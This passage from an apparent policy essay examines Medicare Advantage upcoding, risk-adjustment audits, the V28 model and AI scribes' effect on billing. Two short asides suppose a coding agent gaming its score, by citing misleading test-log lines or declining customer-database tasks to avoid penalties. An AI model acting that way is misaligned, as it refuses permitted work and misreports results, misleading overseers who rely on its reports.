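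In 2018, CMS proposed dropping the adjuster and published a study concluding that errors in traditional Medicare's data don't systematically distort payments to insurers. MedPAC agreed, but CMS stopped relying on the study after commenters challenged its method. CMS then argued that the law requires Medicare to allow for differences between traditional Medicare and private plans when it sets prices, but not when it recovers overpayments, and that the uniform cut in risk scores already accounts for differences in coding.

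Fiedler and colleagues add that the adjuster would be a poor way to correct prices because it would affect only the contracts that CMS audits. That objection is much weaker if CMS audits every contract.

### Extrapolation in court

In February 2023, CMS (2023) adopted a rule that allowed extrapolation for payments from 2018 onwards, without the adjuster. For earlier years, it would recover money only for sampled members. The inspector general estimated that Blue Care Network of Michigan had been overpaid by at least $6.4 million over 2017 and 2018. Because of the cut-off, the inspector general asked it to repay only the $3.4 million for 2018, according to Becker's (*3 Medicare Advantage plans audited for $11.4M in overpayments*).

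The government expected the rule to recover $4.7 billion over ten years, Healthcare Dive reported. That is $470 million a year, less than 3 percent of the roughly $17 billion that CMS estimates unsupported diagnoses cost annually. But the forecast came before CMS decided to audit far more contracts. According to the consultancy BRG (2025), the agency announced in May 2025 that it would audit all eligible contracts for each payment year and use better technology and more medical coders to clear its backlog for 2018 to 2024 by early 2026.

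On 25 September 2025, a federal judge in Texas struck down the 2023 rule in a case brought by Humana. Humana had argued that dropping the adjuster was arbitrary, that CMS couldn't apply the rule to past years, and that CMS had changed its reasons without giving the public a proper chance to comment. The judge ruled for Humana on the last argument, as Mondaq's *Decision Vacating CMS Rule Governing RADV Audits Has Important Implications* explains. He also noted that insurers had relied on the old policy from 2018 to 2023 and could face "enormous unforeseen costs".

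The actuarial firm Milliman's *Federal court vacates 2023 rule CMS RADV audits* stresses that the ruling doesn't address the substance of the rule. CMS might therefore be able to adopt the same policy again after proper notice, although Humana could then repeat its other objections. The government appealed, and a Fifth Circuit scheduling order, *Humana v. Kennedy* (2026), set the hearing for 5 October 2026. On 22 October, Analysis Group still described the dispute as ongoing.

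The audits have continued without the rule. CMS began auditing 2021 payments for 492 contracts in May 2026, according to *The HCC Operator* (2026), a newsletter from the billing company ASP RCM Solutions. But CMS's instructions for the 2020 audits left open whether it would extrapolate. If it recovers money only for sampled members, insurers will keep nearly all of the gain even if every contract is audited.

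### Why targeted error rates are so high

In the Louisiana audit, medical records did not support the diagnosis in 218 of 240 sampled cases, or 91 percent. The auditors had chosen codes that are often wrong, including those for acute strokes, heart attacks and several cancers, so this rate can't be applied to all of Humana's diagnoses. Many of the errors involved conditions from the patient's medical history.

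The inspector general has done similar audits of at least 30 contracts and found no support for 70 percent of the codes checked. For Medicare Advantage as a whole, CMS estimated that 6.09 percent of payments were improper in fiscal year 2025, mostly because insurers hadn't documented diagnoses adequately. The first percentage is of codes rather than payments, but it is probably higher mainly because the inspector general looks where errors are likely.

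Suppose 2 percent of an insurer's codes are of a high-risk type. If 70 percent of those codes and 2 percent of the rest lack support, then about 3 percent of all its codes lack support. An auditor who checked only the high-risk codes would report an error rate of 70 percent, while one who sampled all codes at random would report about 3 percent. Both rates would be correct, but the 70 percent rate can be extrapolated only to other codes of the same high-risk type.

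Targeted audits are still a good way to find false labels, particularly when the auditor can check the labels against data from another source. In May 2026, the inspector general published an audit of members whom a doctor had coded as having an acute stroke, although no hospital had recorded one that year. The auditors checked 97 of these members and found no support for any of the diagnoses, according to LeadingAge's *HHS OIG Says MA Organizations Overpaid $462M*, a notice from an association of care providers. The auditors estimated that such codes had led to $462 million in net overpayments in 2021.

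Since almost all such codes seem to be wrong, Medicare could withhold payment for them until the insurer sends evidence. That would be a step towards external classification, because a doctor's code alone would no longer determine the payment.

In audits of September 2026, the inspector general estimated that Medicare overpaid HumanaChoice and UnitedHealthcare of Wisconsin by almost $180 million in total over 2020 and 2021 (Parduhn 2026, *Federal watchdog accuses Humana, UnitedHealthcare Medicare Advantage plans of upcoding*). HumanaChoice received $131 million of this (Chastain 2026, *HHS OIG*) and UnitedHealthcare received at least $46.9 million (Cathell 2026, *Minnesota-based UnitedHealthcare overbilled Medicare by $47 million*).

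The totals don't show how often the two insurers' codes were wrong, because a large contract with few errors can cost Medicare as much as a small one with many. The totals are also estimates, and Medicare may never recover that much. After an earlier audit of Humana, the law firm WilmerHale noted in *OIG Audit of Humana Medicare Advantage Contract Underscores Continued Scrutiny* (2025) that the litigation over extrapolation will affect whether CMS can collect on such findings.

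### Penalties for fraud

The False Claims Act, a law against defrauding the government, adds a fine that ordinary audits lack. A company that knowingly submits false claims can owe three times the government's loss, plus a penalty for each claim. Paying triple the loss would by itself make false codes unprofitable if the government caught more than one in three of them, and the penalties per claim lower that share.

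But to win a lawsuit under the act, the government has to show that the company knew the claims were false or was reckless about whether they were true. Auditors need to show only that the record doesn't support the code. Such lawsuits are therefore much rarer than audits, and many begin with a whistleblower.

Fiedler and colleagues cite two large settlements from 2026, in which affiliates of Kaiser Permanente agreed to pay $556 million and the insurer Aetna agreed to pay $117.7 million. The act also applies to companies that provide the care. Complete Health, which runs primary care practices in three states, agreed in August to pay $14.1 million to settle a whistleblower's lawsuit accusing it of submitting false diagnosis codes for its older patients (Parduhn, 2026, *Complete Health to pay $14M to settle Medicare Advantage fraud allegations*). Later that month, the home care company Monogram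 Health agreed to pay $2.4 million over similar allegations (Mukherjee, 2026, *Monogram Health to pay $2.4M to settle Medicare Advantage upcoding allegations*).

A settlement ends a case before a court decides whether the codes were false. A company might settle a weak case to avoid the risk of triple damages, or settle a strong one for less than it gained, so settlement amounts are a poor measure of how much false coding there was.

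### Do audits change behaviour?

The best causal evidence on deterrence comes from traditional Medicare and concerns hospital admissions, not diagnosis codes. Maggie Shi's *Monitoring for Waste* (2024) studied a large program in which auditors looked for unnecessary admissions and took back the payments for them.

Shi studied the effect of audits using differences in monitoring, between hospitals and between patients, that plausibly had nothing to do with how the hospitals behaved. Simply comparing heavily and lightly audited hospitals would be misleading if auditors targeted the most wasteful ones. More monitoring led to fewer admissions. Every dollar Medicare spent on monitoring saved $24 to $29, and most of the savings came from care that hospitals no longer provided rather than from payments the auditors reclaimed.

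Shi found no evidence that monitoring harmed affected patients' health, which suggests that hospitals mostly cut care of little value. But hospitals had to spend money to comply, which an early draft, Shi (2021), *The Costs and Benefits of Monitoring Providers*, estimated at $173 for every $1,000 Medicare saved. If that is roughly right, complying cost hospitals at least four times as much as the monitoring cost Medicare. The later version adds that hospitals paid most of these costs at the start, partly for technology to assess whether care was necessary.

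These results may not carry over to false labels, because a hospital has already paid for the care when an auditor rejects an admission. Suppose an unnecessary stay brings in $10,000 and costs the hospital $8,000. The hospital gains $2,000 if nobody objects and loses $8,000 if Medicare takes the payment back, so it loses money on average once auditors reject more than one in five such stays. An insurer spends almost nothing to add a false diagnosis, so if it has to return the payment, it ends up about where it started.

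There seems to be no comparable study of whether Medicare Advantage audits changed coding. Coding intensity rose after 2018 despite the audits, but they had reached few contracts and recovered little money, so we can infer almost nothing from this about what stricter audits would do. The closest evidence is probably the drop in expensive respiratory codes after the hospital lawsuits of the 1990s, which suggests that the threat of heavy penalties can change coding.

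The expanded audits will be difficult to evaluate because, if CMS audits every eligible contract, there will be no unaudited ones for comparison. If the courts allow it, CMS could announce that it will extrapolate in a random half of contracts, then compare coding in the two halves.

Until recently, the audits also came very late. CMS started auditing 2020 payments in March 2026, after insurers had submitted several more years of diagnoses. The delay should shrink, since CMS plans to start auditing 2025 payments in April 2027.

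### When the record is wrong too

Auditors check the code against the medical record and don't examine the patient. If a clinician visits a member at home and records a disease the member doesn't have, with notes that seem to confirm it, the code will pass the audit, just as the false German birth weights would.

A review commissioned by UnitedHealth illustrates both this weakness and the insurers' complaints about audits. The consultancy FTI examined diagnoses from the company's home visits, and UnitedHealth announced that medical records supported 97 percent of them. Becker's reports in *UnitedHealth* that FTI couldn't confirm 17 diagnoses from the home-visit record alone, but accepted 12 of them after UnitedHealth searched the patients' other medical records.

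The 12 reversals show that an unsupported diagnosis can still be true. The evidence may be in another doctor's files, and the insurer has to find it before the deadline. With extrapolation, wrongly rejecting 12 diagnoses worth $3,400 each would add about $8 million to the bill for the hypothetical contract of 40,000 members.

But the 97 percent doesn't measure how many of the patients had the conditions. Notes from a home visit are weak evidence when the company that arranged the visit gains from the diagnosis. Claims from other doctors who treated the condition are better evidence, and UnitedHealth found some for the disputed cases.

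Audits can also overlook errors that cost the insurer money. If auditors start from the codes an insurer submitted, they have little chance of finding a condition the insurer failed to report. Extrapolation estimates how many unsampled codes lack support but doesn't identify them, so false diagnoses can remain in patients' records after the insurer repays the money.

The stroke audit worked because an acute stroke normally leaves a hospital record, and the doctor who enters the code usually doesn't control that record. Patients with many other conditions, such as mild depression or early kidney disease, may never go to hospital for them, so a missing hospital record would not show that the diagnosis was false.

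## What happened when Medicare changed the rule instead of checking the codes

Medicare can also reduce the gain from extra diagnoses without reading medical records. It can lower what a diagnosis is worth, or refuse to count diagnoses from certain sources.

### The same cut for every insurer

The uniform correction of 5.9 percent saves money but barely weakens the incentive to record diagnoses, since a diagnosis that would have added 0.300 to a member's score still adds 0.282. The cut also stays the same when coding changes. According to KFF, MedPAC estimated the extra coding left after the cut at 2 percent in 2016, 10 percent in 2023 and about 4 percent in 2026. The law sets only a minimum cut, and MedPAC notes that CMS has never gone above it. CMS again judged the minimum sufficient in its *Announcement of Calendar Year (CY) 2027 Medicare Advantage (MA) Capitation Rates* (2026).

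Because the cut also applies to insurers that record no more than traditional Medicare does, several organisations asked CMS for tiers, with larger cuts for insurers that code more. Arnold Ventures' *Comments on the CY 2027 Medicare Advantage Advance Rate Notice* (2026), a letter from a philanthropy that favours lower payments to insurers, makes the same request. Suppose insurers whose scores are up to 15 percent too high lose 5.9 percent, and those above that lose 12 percent. An insurer at exactly 15 percent would get 1.15 × 0.941 = 1.082 times the right payment. At 16 percent it would get only 1.021 times, and it would have to pass 23 percent to get more than it did at 15. Some insurers would probably stop just below the boundary, but within each tier an extra code would still earn nearly its full payment.

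CMS could go further and cut each insurer's scores by that insurer's own excess. But with MedPAC's measure, diagnoses would then have no effect on the insurer's average score. In the formula given earlier, an insurer with average risk score R and demographic score D has an excess of (R / R_TM) / (D / D_TM). Dividing R by that excess leaves R_TM × D / D_TM, which doesn't depend on R. The insurer would gain nothing by adding codes, but it would also receive nothing extra for members who really were sicker than others of their age and sex.

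A milder proposal was to apply the cut only to the part of the score that comes from diagnoses, since insurers can't change their members' ages. If diagnoses made up half of the average score, that half would need a cut of 11.8 percent to save the same amount. The diagnosis worth 0.300 would then add 0.265. CMS replied that the law requires it to adjust risk scores, which include both parts.

### One price for mild and severe cases

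V28, the new payment model, changes how much Medicare pays private insurers for the conditions they record. *Exposure to the new Medicare Advantage risk adjustment model varies across insurers* (Marr, Ryan and Meyers, 2026) gives protein-calorie malnutrition and angina as examples of conditions V28 no longer pays for, because private insurers recorded them much more often than traditional Medicare did. V28 still pays for diabetes, but now pays the same amount with or without complications. It pays a single rate for the three least severe of six heart failure categories, and still pays more for the most severe cases.

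These single prices are the closest medical equivalent to a category-independent penalty. Suppose Medicare used to pay insurers an extra $1,000 a year for a member with diabetes and $3,000 if the member also had complications, and half of the members with diabetes have complications. A single price would be about $2,000. An insurer that already reports a member's diabetes used to gain $2,000 by adding a complication, and would now gain nothing.

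But the insurer now gains more by reporting mild diabetes in someone who had no diagnosis, because that label brings in $2,000 instead of $1,000. Merging two categories removes the incentive to misreport at the boundary between them but can increase it at the next one. The insurer also receives $1,000 too little for each member with complications and $1,000 too much for each member without, so it has a new reason to prefer the healthier ones.

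CMS chose good diagnoses to target. In a letter to the agency, MedPAC (2024) reported that insurers with high coding overall also recorded more of the discretionary diagnoses that V28 drops or merges.

### How much V28 changed

In *Medicare Advantage coding intensity during the first year*, Johnson (2026), an analyst at MedPAC, calculated scores for 2024 under both models and found that scores in Medicare Advantage were higher than those of similar people in traditional Medicare by 18 percent under the old model and 9 percent under V28. Only a third of each payment in 2024 depended on V28, but the change still saved Medicare an estimated $10 billion.

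Insurers that coded more generally lost more:

| Extra coding under the old model | Change under V28, in percentage points | Share of members |
|---|---|---|
| Above 25% | −23.3 | 1.5% |
| 20 to 25% | −11.5 | 20.0% |
| 15 to 20% | −8.5 | 30.8% |
| 10 to 15% | −5.5 | 19.3% |
| 5 to 10% | −5.0 | 4.2% |
| 0 to 5% | −7.9 | 9.1% |
| −10 to 0% | −1.6 | 4.8% |
| Below −10% | +0.3 | 0.2% |

An insurer at 22.5 percent would drop to about 11 percent, and one at 12.5 percent to about 7, narrowing the gap between them from 10 points to 4. But an insurer in the 0 to 5 percent group that started at 2.5 percent would fall to about 5.4 percent below traditional Medicare under V28, and the uniform cut would then leave its scores about 11 percent too low. That may overstate the harm, because MedPAC's measure doesn't distinguish sparse coding from healthy members.

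Marr and colleagues ran diagnoses from 2021 through both models and found that V28 lowered scores by 5.8 percent on average. The drop was 17.9 percent at SCAN, 8 percent at UnitedHealthcare and almost zero at Blue Cross Blue Shield of Michigan. When one contract's coding intensity was 10 points higher than another's, V28 lowered its scores by about 3 points more. The uniform cut offsets only about 0.6 of those 10 points.

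Illness could explain part of this relationship. A contract with many sick members would look like a heavy coder on MedPAC's measure, and it would also have more diagnoses for V28 to drop. Contracts with the largest shares of Hispanic members lost 10.8 percent, and these data can't separate excess coding from payment for real disease in that loss. The new model also used more recent costs and a newer set of diagnosis codes, so dropping and merging categories doesn't explain the whole change.

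### Did insurers move to codes that still pay?

Much of the difference in coding came from codes that still count toward payment under V28. Johnson looked at the ten conditions that had contributed most to the difference under the old model. The codes that V28 dropped accounted for 30 percent of the difference in how often the two branches recorded these conditions, mostly in vascular disease, mental health, and blood and immune disorders. The other 70 percent came from codes that remain, mainly for diabetes, heart failure, chronic lung disease and morbid obesity. Just 29 of the remaining codes made up 52 percent of the difference.

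Diabetes and heart failure are on that list even though V28 merged their severity levels. Paying one rate for a disease regardless of severity stops an insurer from gaining by exaggerating the severity, but the insurer still gains by recording the disease in more people.

Early figures suggest that insurers couldn't quickly make up what they lost. In a supplementary analysis, Marr and colleagues found that scores fell in 2024 at some of the insurers most exposed to V28, including SCAN, Kaiser and Cigna, and rose at some of the less exposed ones. This is a weak test of whether insurers can adapt, because the 2024 scores came from diagnoses made in 2023, the year CMS proposed V28, and two-thirds of the 2024 payment still followed the old rules.

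In its fact sheet *2027 Medicare Advantage and Part D Rate Announcement* (2026), CMS projects from recent trends that Medicare Advantage scores will rise by 2.5 percent in 2027. CMS reports that scores in traditional Medicare grew by 1.8 percent a year from 2022 to 2025. If both trends continue, the gap will widen by about 0.7 percentage points a year, which would take more than twelve years to undo the 8.8 points that V28 removed. Insurers could regain those points sooner if they learn which of the remaining codes are easiest to add. The HHS Office of Inspector General has announced a comparison of coding under the two models, *Trends, Patterns, and Key Comparisons Related to CMS-HCC Risk Adjustment*, which should help show whether they are doing so.

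Members seem to have lost little so far. Arnold Ventures cites research by Jacobs and Kronick, which found that insurers absorbed more than three-quarters of the lost revenue and left benefits and premiums largely unchanged.

### Diagnoses that no visit supports

For 2027, CMS kept the price list the same but restricted where a diagnosis may come from. An insurer that finds an unbilled diagnosis in a chart review can link it to a particular visit or submit it "unlinked", without saying which visit it came from. Traditional Medicare has no such procedure. According to Arnold Ventures, an analysis of billions of records found that 97 percent of chart reviews added diagnoses instead of removing them.

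Insurers submitted 88.8 million unlinked records in 2023. CMS searched for a visit with the same patient and provider within three days of each record's date, and found none for about 85 percent of the records, roughly 75 million. From 2027, diagnoses from unlinked records no longer count towards risk scores. CMS also excluded diagnoses from telephone calls without video, but its guidance had never allowed them, and the average effect of that exclusion is zero.

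The main exception is for members who switch insurers. The new insurer may not have the old one's records of visits, so it can still submit unlinked diagnoses for those members. The two insurers must have different parent companies, because otherwise a company could qualify by moving members between its own contracts. The exception doesn't cover people who come from traditional Medicare.

CMS expects the exclusion to lower payments by 1.53 percent, compared with 1.78 percent without the exception. By the agency's figures, the exception is worth about $1.3 billion a year to insurers.

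The savings could be smaller than expected, because insurers can still be paid for a diagnosis if they link it to a visit. About 13 million of the unlinked records already matched a visit. Insurers have until at least the end of January 2028 to submit their data for 2027, which gives them time to search for more matches. CMS says it adopted the rule to make the data more reliable, not to affect scores in any particular way. A linked diagnosis is at least easier to audit, since the auditor knows which record should support it.

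A similar rule for the coding agent would be to ignore any "minor" label that doesn't cite a line in the test log. The agent could still cite a misleading line, but a reviewer would know which line to check.

### Home assessments

Medicare still counts diagnoses from linked chart reviews and from health risk assessments, including those done by nurses whom insurers send to members' homes. MedPAC and the inspector general have recommended excluding diagnoses that come only from these assessments, and Arnold Ventures calls this the natural next step. The savings could be large, because chart reviews and assessments together account for about half of the extra coding.

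In a letter to CMS published by Brookings (2026), the economist Matthew Fiedler expects insurers to look for the same diagnoses elsewhere. They could pay doctors to put every condition on the original bill, or encourage members to make extra visits. Doctor's appointments might then replace nurse's visits for recording diagnoses, which would take more of everyone's time. Fiedler also cites evidence that diagnoses from these sources help predict a member's costs. Without them, Medicare would be worse at telling which insurers have sicker members.

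Medicare could also narrow the gap by counting more diagnoses in traditional Medicare. Doctors there often record a chronic condition one year and omit it the next, so Arnold Ventures suggests using two years of data for both branches. Suppose doctors in traditional Medicare record a lasting condition in 70 percent of years and insurers record it in 95 percent. If a diagnosis in either of two years counts, and omissions in one year are unrelated to those in the next, the figures rise to 91 and nearly 100 percent, and the gap shrinks from 25 points to 9. Insurers could do little to undo this, because the change comes from fuller records of people they don't cover.

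### The recalibration that CMS dropped

In January 2026, CMS had also proposed recalculating V28's prices from 2023 diagnoses and 2024 costs, instead of 2018 diagnoses and 2019 costs. Together with a yearly adjustment that keeps the average score in traditional Medicare at 1, this would have lowered payments by 3.32 percent. In April, CMS kept the old prices, which left only the yearly adjustment, which lowers payments by 1.12 percent. Based on CMS's own conversion of percentages into dollars, keeping the old prices was worth around $11 billion to insurers in 2027.

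CMS explained that insurers needed more time to adjust to V28, which had only just taken full effect, but it didn't accept that the new prices were wrong. Many commenters had objected that the 2024 data included inflated spending on skin substitutes, a type of wound covering. When CMS cut the price of skin substitutes by 90 percent and recalculated, Medicare Advantage scores fell by another 0.1 percent, so the correction insurers asked for would have cost them slightly more on average.

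According to CMS, prices fell for many conditions mainly because doctors in traditional Medicare now record more diagnoses. If they add milder cases, the average cost of a patient with that diagnosis falls, and so does the price Medicare sets for it. By keeping the old prices, Medicare keeps paying insurers as if doctors still coded as they did in 2018. CMS warned that a model becomes less accurate with age and that a longer wait makes the eventual change more abrupt. An analyst quoted by Healthcare Dive in January had predicted "intense advocacy efforts" from insurers, but it isn't clear from CMS's explanation whether lobbying or the stated concern for stability decided the matter.

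CMS is also still considering prices based on Medicare Advantage's own records. In the earlier diabetes example, such prices stopped Medicare from paying twice for cases that doctors in traditional Medicare had missed. But that example assumed Medicare would pay the new prices without adjustment, and Medicare scales scores so that the average in traditional Medicare is 1. At $9,000 per person and $4,500 per recorded case, the predicted cost of 100 people in traditional Medicare, where doctors record only 10 of the 20 cases, is $945,000. Their actual cost is $990,000. If Medicare scales the prices up to match, the insurer receives about $1,037,000 for 100 identical members, which is 4.8 percent too much, compared with 4 percent under the old prices.

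According to the Brookings letter, the coding problem could grow or shrink after such a change, depending on which patients receive the extra diagnoses. Medicare would therefore still need to correct for coding, but the change might make that legally harder.

### Asking the patients

All these rules still start from diagnoses that the insurer submits. Duke-Margolis' *Modernizing Medicare Risk Adjustment and Performance Measurement* (2024) explains that Medicare built its system on these diagnoses because claims were among the best electronic data available about two decades ago. Under true external classification, someone other than the insurer would supply the information.

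One option is to ask members about their health. McWilliams, Weinreb and colleagues (2025), in *Use of patient health survey data for risk adjustment*, combined people's answers to existing health surveys with a shorter list of diagnoses. The combined score weakened the incentive to code and modestly reduced the incentive to prefer healthier patients. McWilliams and colleagues call this a proof of concept. Because it used existing surveys, the analysis can't show how answers might change once large payments depended on them.

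Surveys also introduce chance errors, because Medicare could survey a sample of each insurer's members and use the average. If individual scores average 1 with a standard deviation of 0.8, a sample of 400 people gives a standard error of 0.8 / √400 = 0.04, or 4 percent of the payment. With 10,000 people, the error falls to 0.8 percent. Large insurers could easily supply that many, but a small plan may not have enough members. McWilliams and colleagues conclude that neither sampling error nor missing answers should rule the method out.

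Medicare already uses a survey to set payments for some plans that look after frail people. The survey asks members whether they have difficulty with everyday activities, and Medicare pays a plan more if many of them do. In comments to CMS for 2027, plans complained that few members reply, especially those with dementia, and that this makes their members look healthier than they are. Some asked CMS to let their staff offer help with the form, and one commenter suggested surveying only members who need nursing-home care.

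CMS refused both requests because the law requires it to measure the frailty of all members, and because help from staff could raise scores at the plans that gave the most help. A family member may still answer for someone who can't. The complaint about dementia is reasonable, since a person too ill to fill in the form doesn't count as frail. But if staff helped members answer, the plan would regain some influence over the label.

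### Inferring illness from care

Medicare could also work out how sick people are from the care they receive. Under a pure "inferred risk" system, reported diagnoses wouldn't count. An insurer can add a diagnosis with a few keystrokes, whereas it has to pay for a service.

Fiedler nevertheless thinks this could be worse than the present system. The formula would need to include many kinds of service to predict costs as well as diagnoses do, and insurers would gain by providing more of them. If a drug costs $300 a year and raises the payment by $2,000, an insurer gains when doctors prescribe it to people who hardly need it. This is the problem of changing the case to make the label true. A false diagnosis wastes Medicare's money but often doesn't change the patient's care, while an unnecessary drug may harm the patient.

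The Brookings letter is more favourable to supplementing the diagnoses with a few services that doctors are unlikely to provide without good reason. Dialysis might qualify, since doctors would not give it to people with healthy kidneys to earn a higher payment. CMS already counts certain prescription drugs in the individual health insurance market, which has modestly improved its predictions. Arnold Ventures adds that drug data miss any condition without a drug treatment.

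Medicare could also pay part of the actual bill for the most expensive members, which economists call reinsurance, and rely less on diagnoses for the rest. Suppose Medicare covered 60 percent of a member's costs above $50,000. If a member cost $150,000, Medicare would pay the insurer $60,000 of that, whatever diagnoses the insurer had reported. But the insurer would bear only 40 cents of each dollar above $50,000, so it would have less reason to avoid unnecessary care.

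Insurers could also manipulate prices. An insurer could agree to pay a hospital more for its most expensive patients in return for lower prices on everyone else, which would shift costs to Medicare. This would be especially easy if the same company owned both the insurer and the hospital. Fiedler proposes calculating the bill at traditional Medicare's prices, whatever the insurer paid.

### The cost of ignoring diagnoses

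Diagnoses are worthless to an insurer only if its payment doesn't depend on them, and Medicare once came close to that. When it began paying private plans by risk in 1985, it set payments at 95 percent of what it spent in traditional Medicare and adjusted them mainly for facts such as age and sex. Medicare expected the plans to be more efficient and wanted taxpayers to share the savings.

Under this rule, plans could not earn more by upcoding, but they could by enrolling healthier people. Suppose 100 people of the same age and sex cost traditional Medicare $9,000 each, plus another $4,500 for each of the 20 with diabetes. The average is $9,900, so a plan would receive 95 percent of that, or $9,405, for every member. If 20 of its 100 members had diabetes, Medicare would save the intended 5 percent. If only 9 did, the members would have cost an average of $9,405 in traditional Medicare, so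 Medicare would save nothing. With fewer than 9, it would lose money.

Research from the period generally found that people who joined private plans had cost Medicare less before joining than others of the same age and sex. The total paid to plans is a poor measure of how much this difference mattered. MedPAC reports that private plans have never cost Medicare less than traditional coverage, but attributes this to policies that raised plan payments, including higher rates to attract plans to some areas.

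Favourable selection persists even though Medicare now pays by diagnosis. MedPAC estimates its cost in 2026 at more than twice that of coding, so a reform that ignored diagnoses would remove the smaller cost and probably increase the larger one. Insurers can benefit from selection without turning anyone away. The Brookings letter suggests that narrow networks of doctors in Medicare Advantage may partly reflect the incentive to select, because people who expect to need a lot of care tend to want a wide choice.

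An AI developer can often avoid this problem by deciding which tasks the model receives. With a flat penalty per error, a coding agent that is allowed to decline tasks would turn down work on the customer database to improve its score. It can't do that if it has to take every task.

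## What AI documentation and coding tools did to recorded severity

Many American hospitals and doctors now use language models to help write the records that determine their payments. An AI scribe records the doctor's conversation with the patient and drafts the clinical note, which the doctor reviews, edits and signs (*Accelerating ambient AI scribe enterprise-scale deployment*). Coding software searches notes, laboratory results and lists of existing conditions, and proposes billing codes. *Taming the Real-world Complexities in CPT E/M Coding with Large Language Models* (2025) describes one such tool, from Oracle Health, that assigns billing levels to doctor's visits.

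AI documentation and coding tools spread quickly. *Rising Coding Intensity and Its Impact on Health Care Affordability* (Wennberg, Fressin and colleagues, 2026) cites an autumn 2024 survey of 43 non-profit hospitals and health systems. Sixty percent were testing or using AI scribes, and 45 percent were doing the same with automatic coding software.

### Who is optimising

In the training experiments described earlier, a model's labels changed because its own score depended on them. The hospital studies observe what hospitals bill when they use AI and payment depends on the category. None of them shows that a model's labels changed because of how the model was scored, or that a developer trained a model on billing revenue. Published research on medical coding uses measures other than revenue. *Can Post-Training Turn LLMs into Good Medical Coders?* (2026), for example, scores its trained models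 on how many of the correct codes they find and how many of the codes they assign are correct, regardless of what each code pays.

The hospital has the financial incentive because it chooses the software and receives the payment, and vendors market to that incentive. Wennberg and colleagues found one vendor advertising $13,000 in extra income per clinician per year and another promising five dollars for every dollar spent. Dai, Kvedar and Polsky (2025), in *Policy brief*, note that vendors used to sell scribes mainly as a way to save doctors time and now also promote them as a source of revenue. A model given no price information could therefore still raise bills, since hospitals have reason to keep the products that bring in the most money.

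### Doctors who adopted scribes

The most careful study comes from the University of California, San Francisco (UCSF). *Ambient Artificial Intelligence Scribes and Physician Financial Productivity* (Holmgren, Fenton and colleagues, 2026) followed 1,565 physicians from January 2023 to April 2025, 698 of whom adopted an AI scribe. The study measured billing in relative value units, which Medicare assigns to each service and multiplies by a dollar rate.

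After physicians adopted the scribe, their weekly billing rose by 1.81 units and their weekly visits by 0.80, relative to the other physicians. UCSF reported these increases as 5.8 and 2.8 percent in a press release, which means adopters billed about 3 percent more units per visit (1.058 / 1.028 ≈ 1.029). Roughly half of the gain came from extra visits and half from billing more per visit. The total gain was worth $3,044 per physician per year at Medicare's rates, less than a quarter of what the vendor advertises.

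The extra units per visit could come from additional services, more accurate codes or exaggerated ones, and Holmgren and colleagues call for research to find out which. Insurers rejected adopters' claims no more often than other physicians', but this is weak evidence that the codes were right. The scribe drafts the note, and an insurer that compares a claim with the note will accept whatever the note supports.

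The physicians also chose whether and when to use a scribe, and those who expected to benefit may have started first. This is less of a worry because billing followed similar trends in both groups before adoption. The study covers only one health system, which earns money from the visits in the study.

Scribes can increase billing units even where fees matter much less. The Veterans Health Administration, a tax-funded health system, randomly assigned human scribes to some of its clinics. *Effect of a National VHA Medical Scribe Pilot on Provider Productivity* found that cardiologists and orthopaedic specialists with scribes had more visits and billing units per full-time post than those without. A rise in units alone therefore doesn't show that anyone was trying to inflate bills.

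### Were earlier visits under-coded?

Trilliant Health's *Increased Outpatient Coding Intensity Following Hospital Adoption of AI-Enabled Scribing* examined six large health systems that had announced their use of AI scribes. Doctors bill office visits at up to five levels, based on the complexity of their decisions or the time they spend. Between 2018 and 2024, the share of visits billed at the top two levels rose by about 12 to 20 percentage points for new patients and 7 to 12 points for established ones. At one system, that share reached 80 percent for new patients.

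Trilliant Health thinks doctors used to choose billing levels that were too low, because their notes were incomplete or they feared prosecution under the False Claims Act. It also thinks AI scribes capture more of the visit and software applies the billing rules more consistently than people do. Its research chief, Allison Oakes, said in Healthcare Innovation's *What's the Link Between Ambient Scribes and Increased Coding Intensity?* that hospitals are Trilliant's main customers. She also said there was no hard evidence yet to show whether the higher levels reflect more accurate coding or exaggeration.

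The study can't show that scribes caused the increase, because it has no comparison group of health systems without them and much of the period came before scribes were common. New rules in 2021 also changed how doctors choose the level of a visit. Trilliant had earlier found that the second-highest level for established patients rose from 38.5 to 45.0 percent of visits to doctors' offices between 2018 and 2023. That 6.5-point increase is near the lower end of the range at the six systems, although the two analyses cover different years and levels.

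Other evidence on whether scribes make records more complete is mixed. Dai and colleagues cite a study of a Texas cancer practice where the average number of diagnoses recorded per visit rose from 3.0 to 4.1. But *Ambient AI Scribes and Emergency Department Documentation Burden* found that notes written with a scribe were 690 characters shorter than comparable notes written without one. A shorter note can still list more diagnoses, so length is a poor measure of completeness.

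Trilliant also argues that fraud on this scale would require a conspiracy among vendors or among doctors at unrelated health systems, but hospitals that face the same prices can all exaggerate without consulting each other. German hospitals, for example, didn't need a conspiracy to record thousands of babies' birth weights as just below the payment thresholds.

### The insurers' estimates

The Blue Cross Blue Shield Association (BCBSA) published two analyses in 2026 that link higher hospital spending to AI. BCBSA represents insurers that pay hospitals' bills, so its members would save money if hospitals reported fewer severe cases.

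In the first study, released in March, Wennberg and colleagues examined hospital claims from April 2022 to March 2025 for types of stay that earn hospitals more money when they record a complication. The share of these stays with a recorded complication rose by 13.1 percentage points, to 59.8 percent, in the tenth of hospitals where it grew fastest, and by 4.2 points in the others.

This comparison ranks hospitals by how much their coding grew, not by whether they used AI. Any ranking has a top tenth, so the gap doesn't show what caused the growth. Crespin and colleagues found that hospitals were coding more intensely long before these tools existed.

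The more informative part of the analysis concerns anaemia after childbirth, which follows heavy bleeding and which doctors sometimes treat with a blood transfusion. Wennberg and colleagues compared hospitals where this diagnosis had become much more common with the rest:

| Share of maternity stays | April–June 2022 | January–March 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Fast-growing hospitals: anaemia recorded | 4.0% | 12.3% |
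| Fast-growing hospitals: transfusion given | 0.8% | 1.2% |
| Other hospitals: anaemia recorded | 7.9% | 8.2% |
| Other hospitals: transfusion given | 1.1% | 1.1% |

The fast-growing hospitals started at about half the rate of the others, so they may have been missing real cases. Better records could explain a rise to around 8 percent, but the further rise to 12.3 percent is harder to explain. These hospitals gave only about one extra transfusion for every 21 extra diagnoses, compared with about one for every five diagnoses in 2022, so most of the added diagnoses were probably mild or false.

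One insurer checked patients' charts at a hospital system where the anaemia diagnosis had risen from 2.9 to 23.5 percent of maternity stays. Fewer than 20 percent of the cases it reviewed met the clinical criteria. This is the analysis's best evidence of false codes, but the insurer chose an extreme example and used its own obstetrician in the review.

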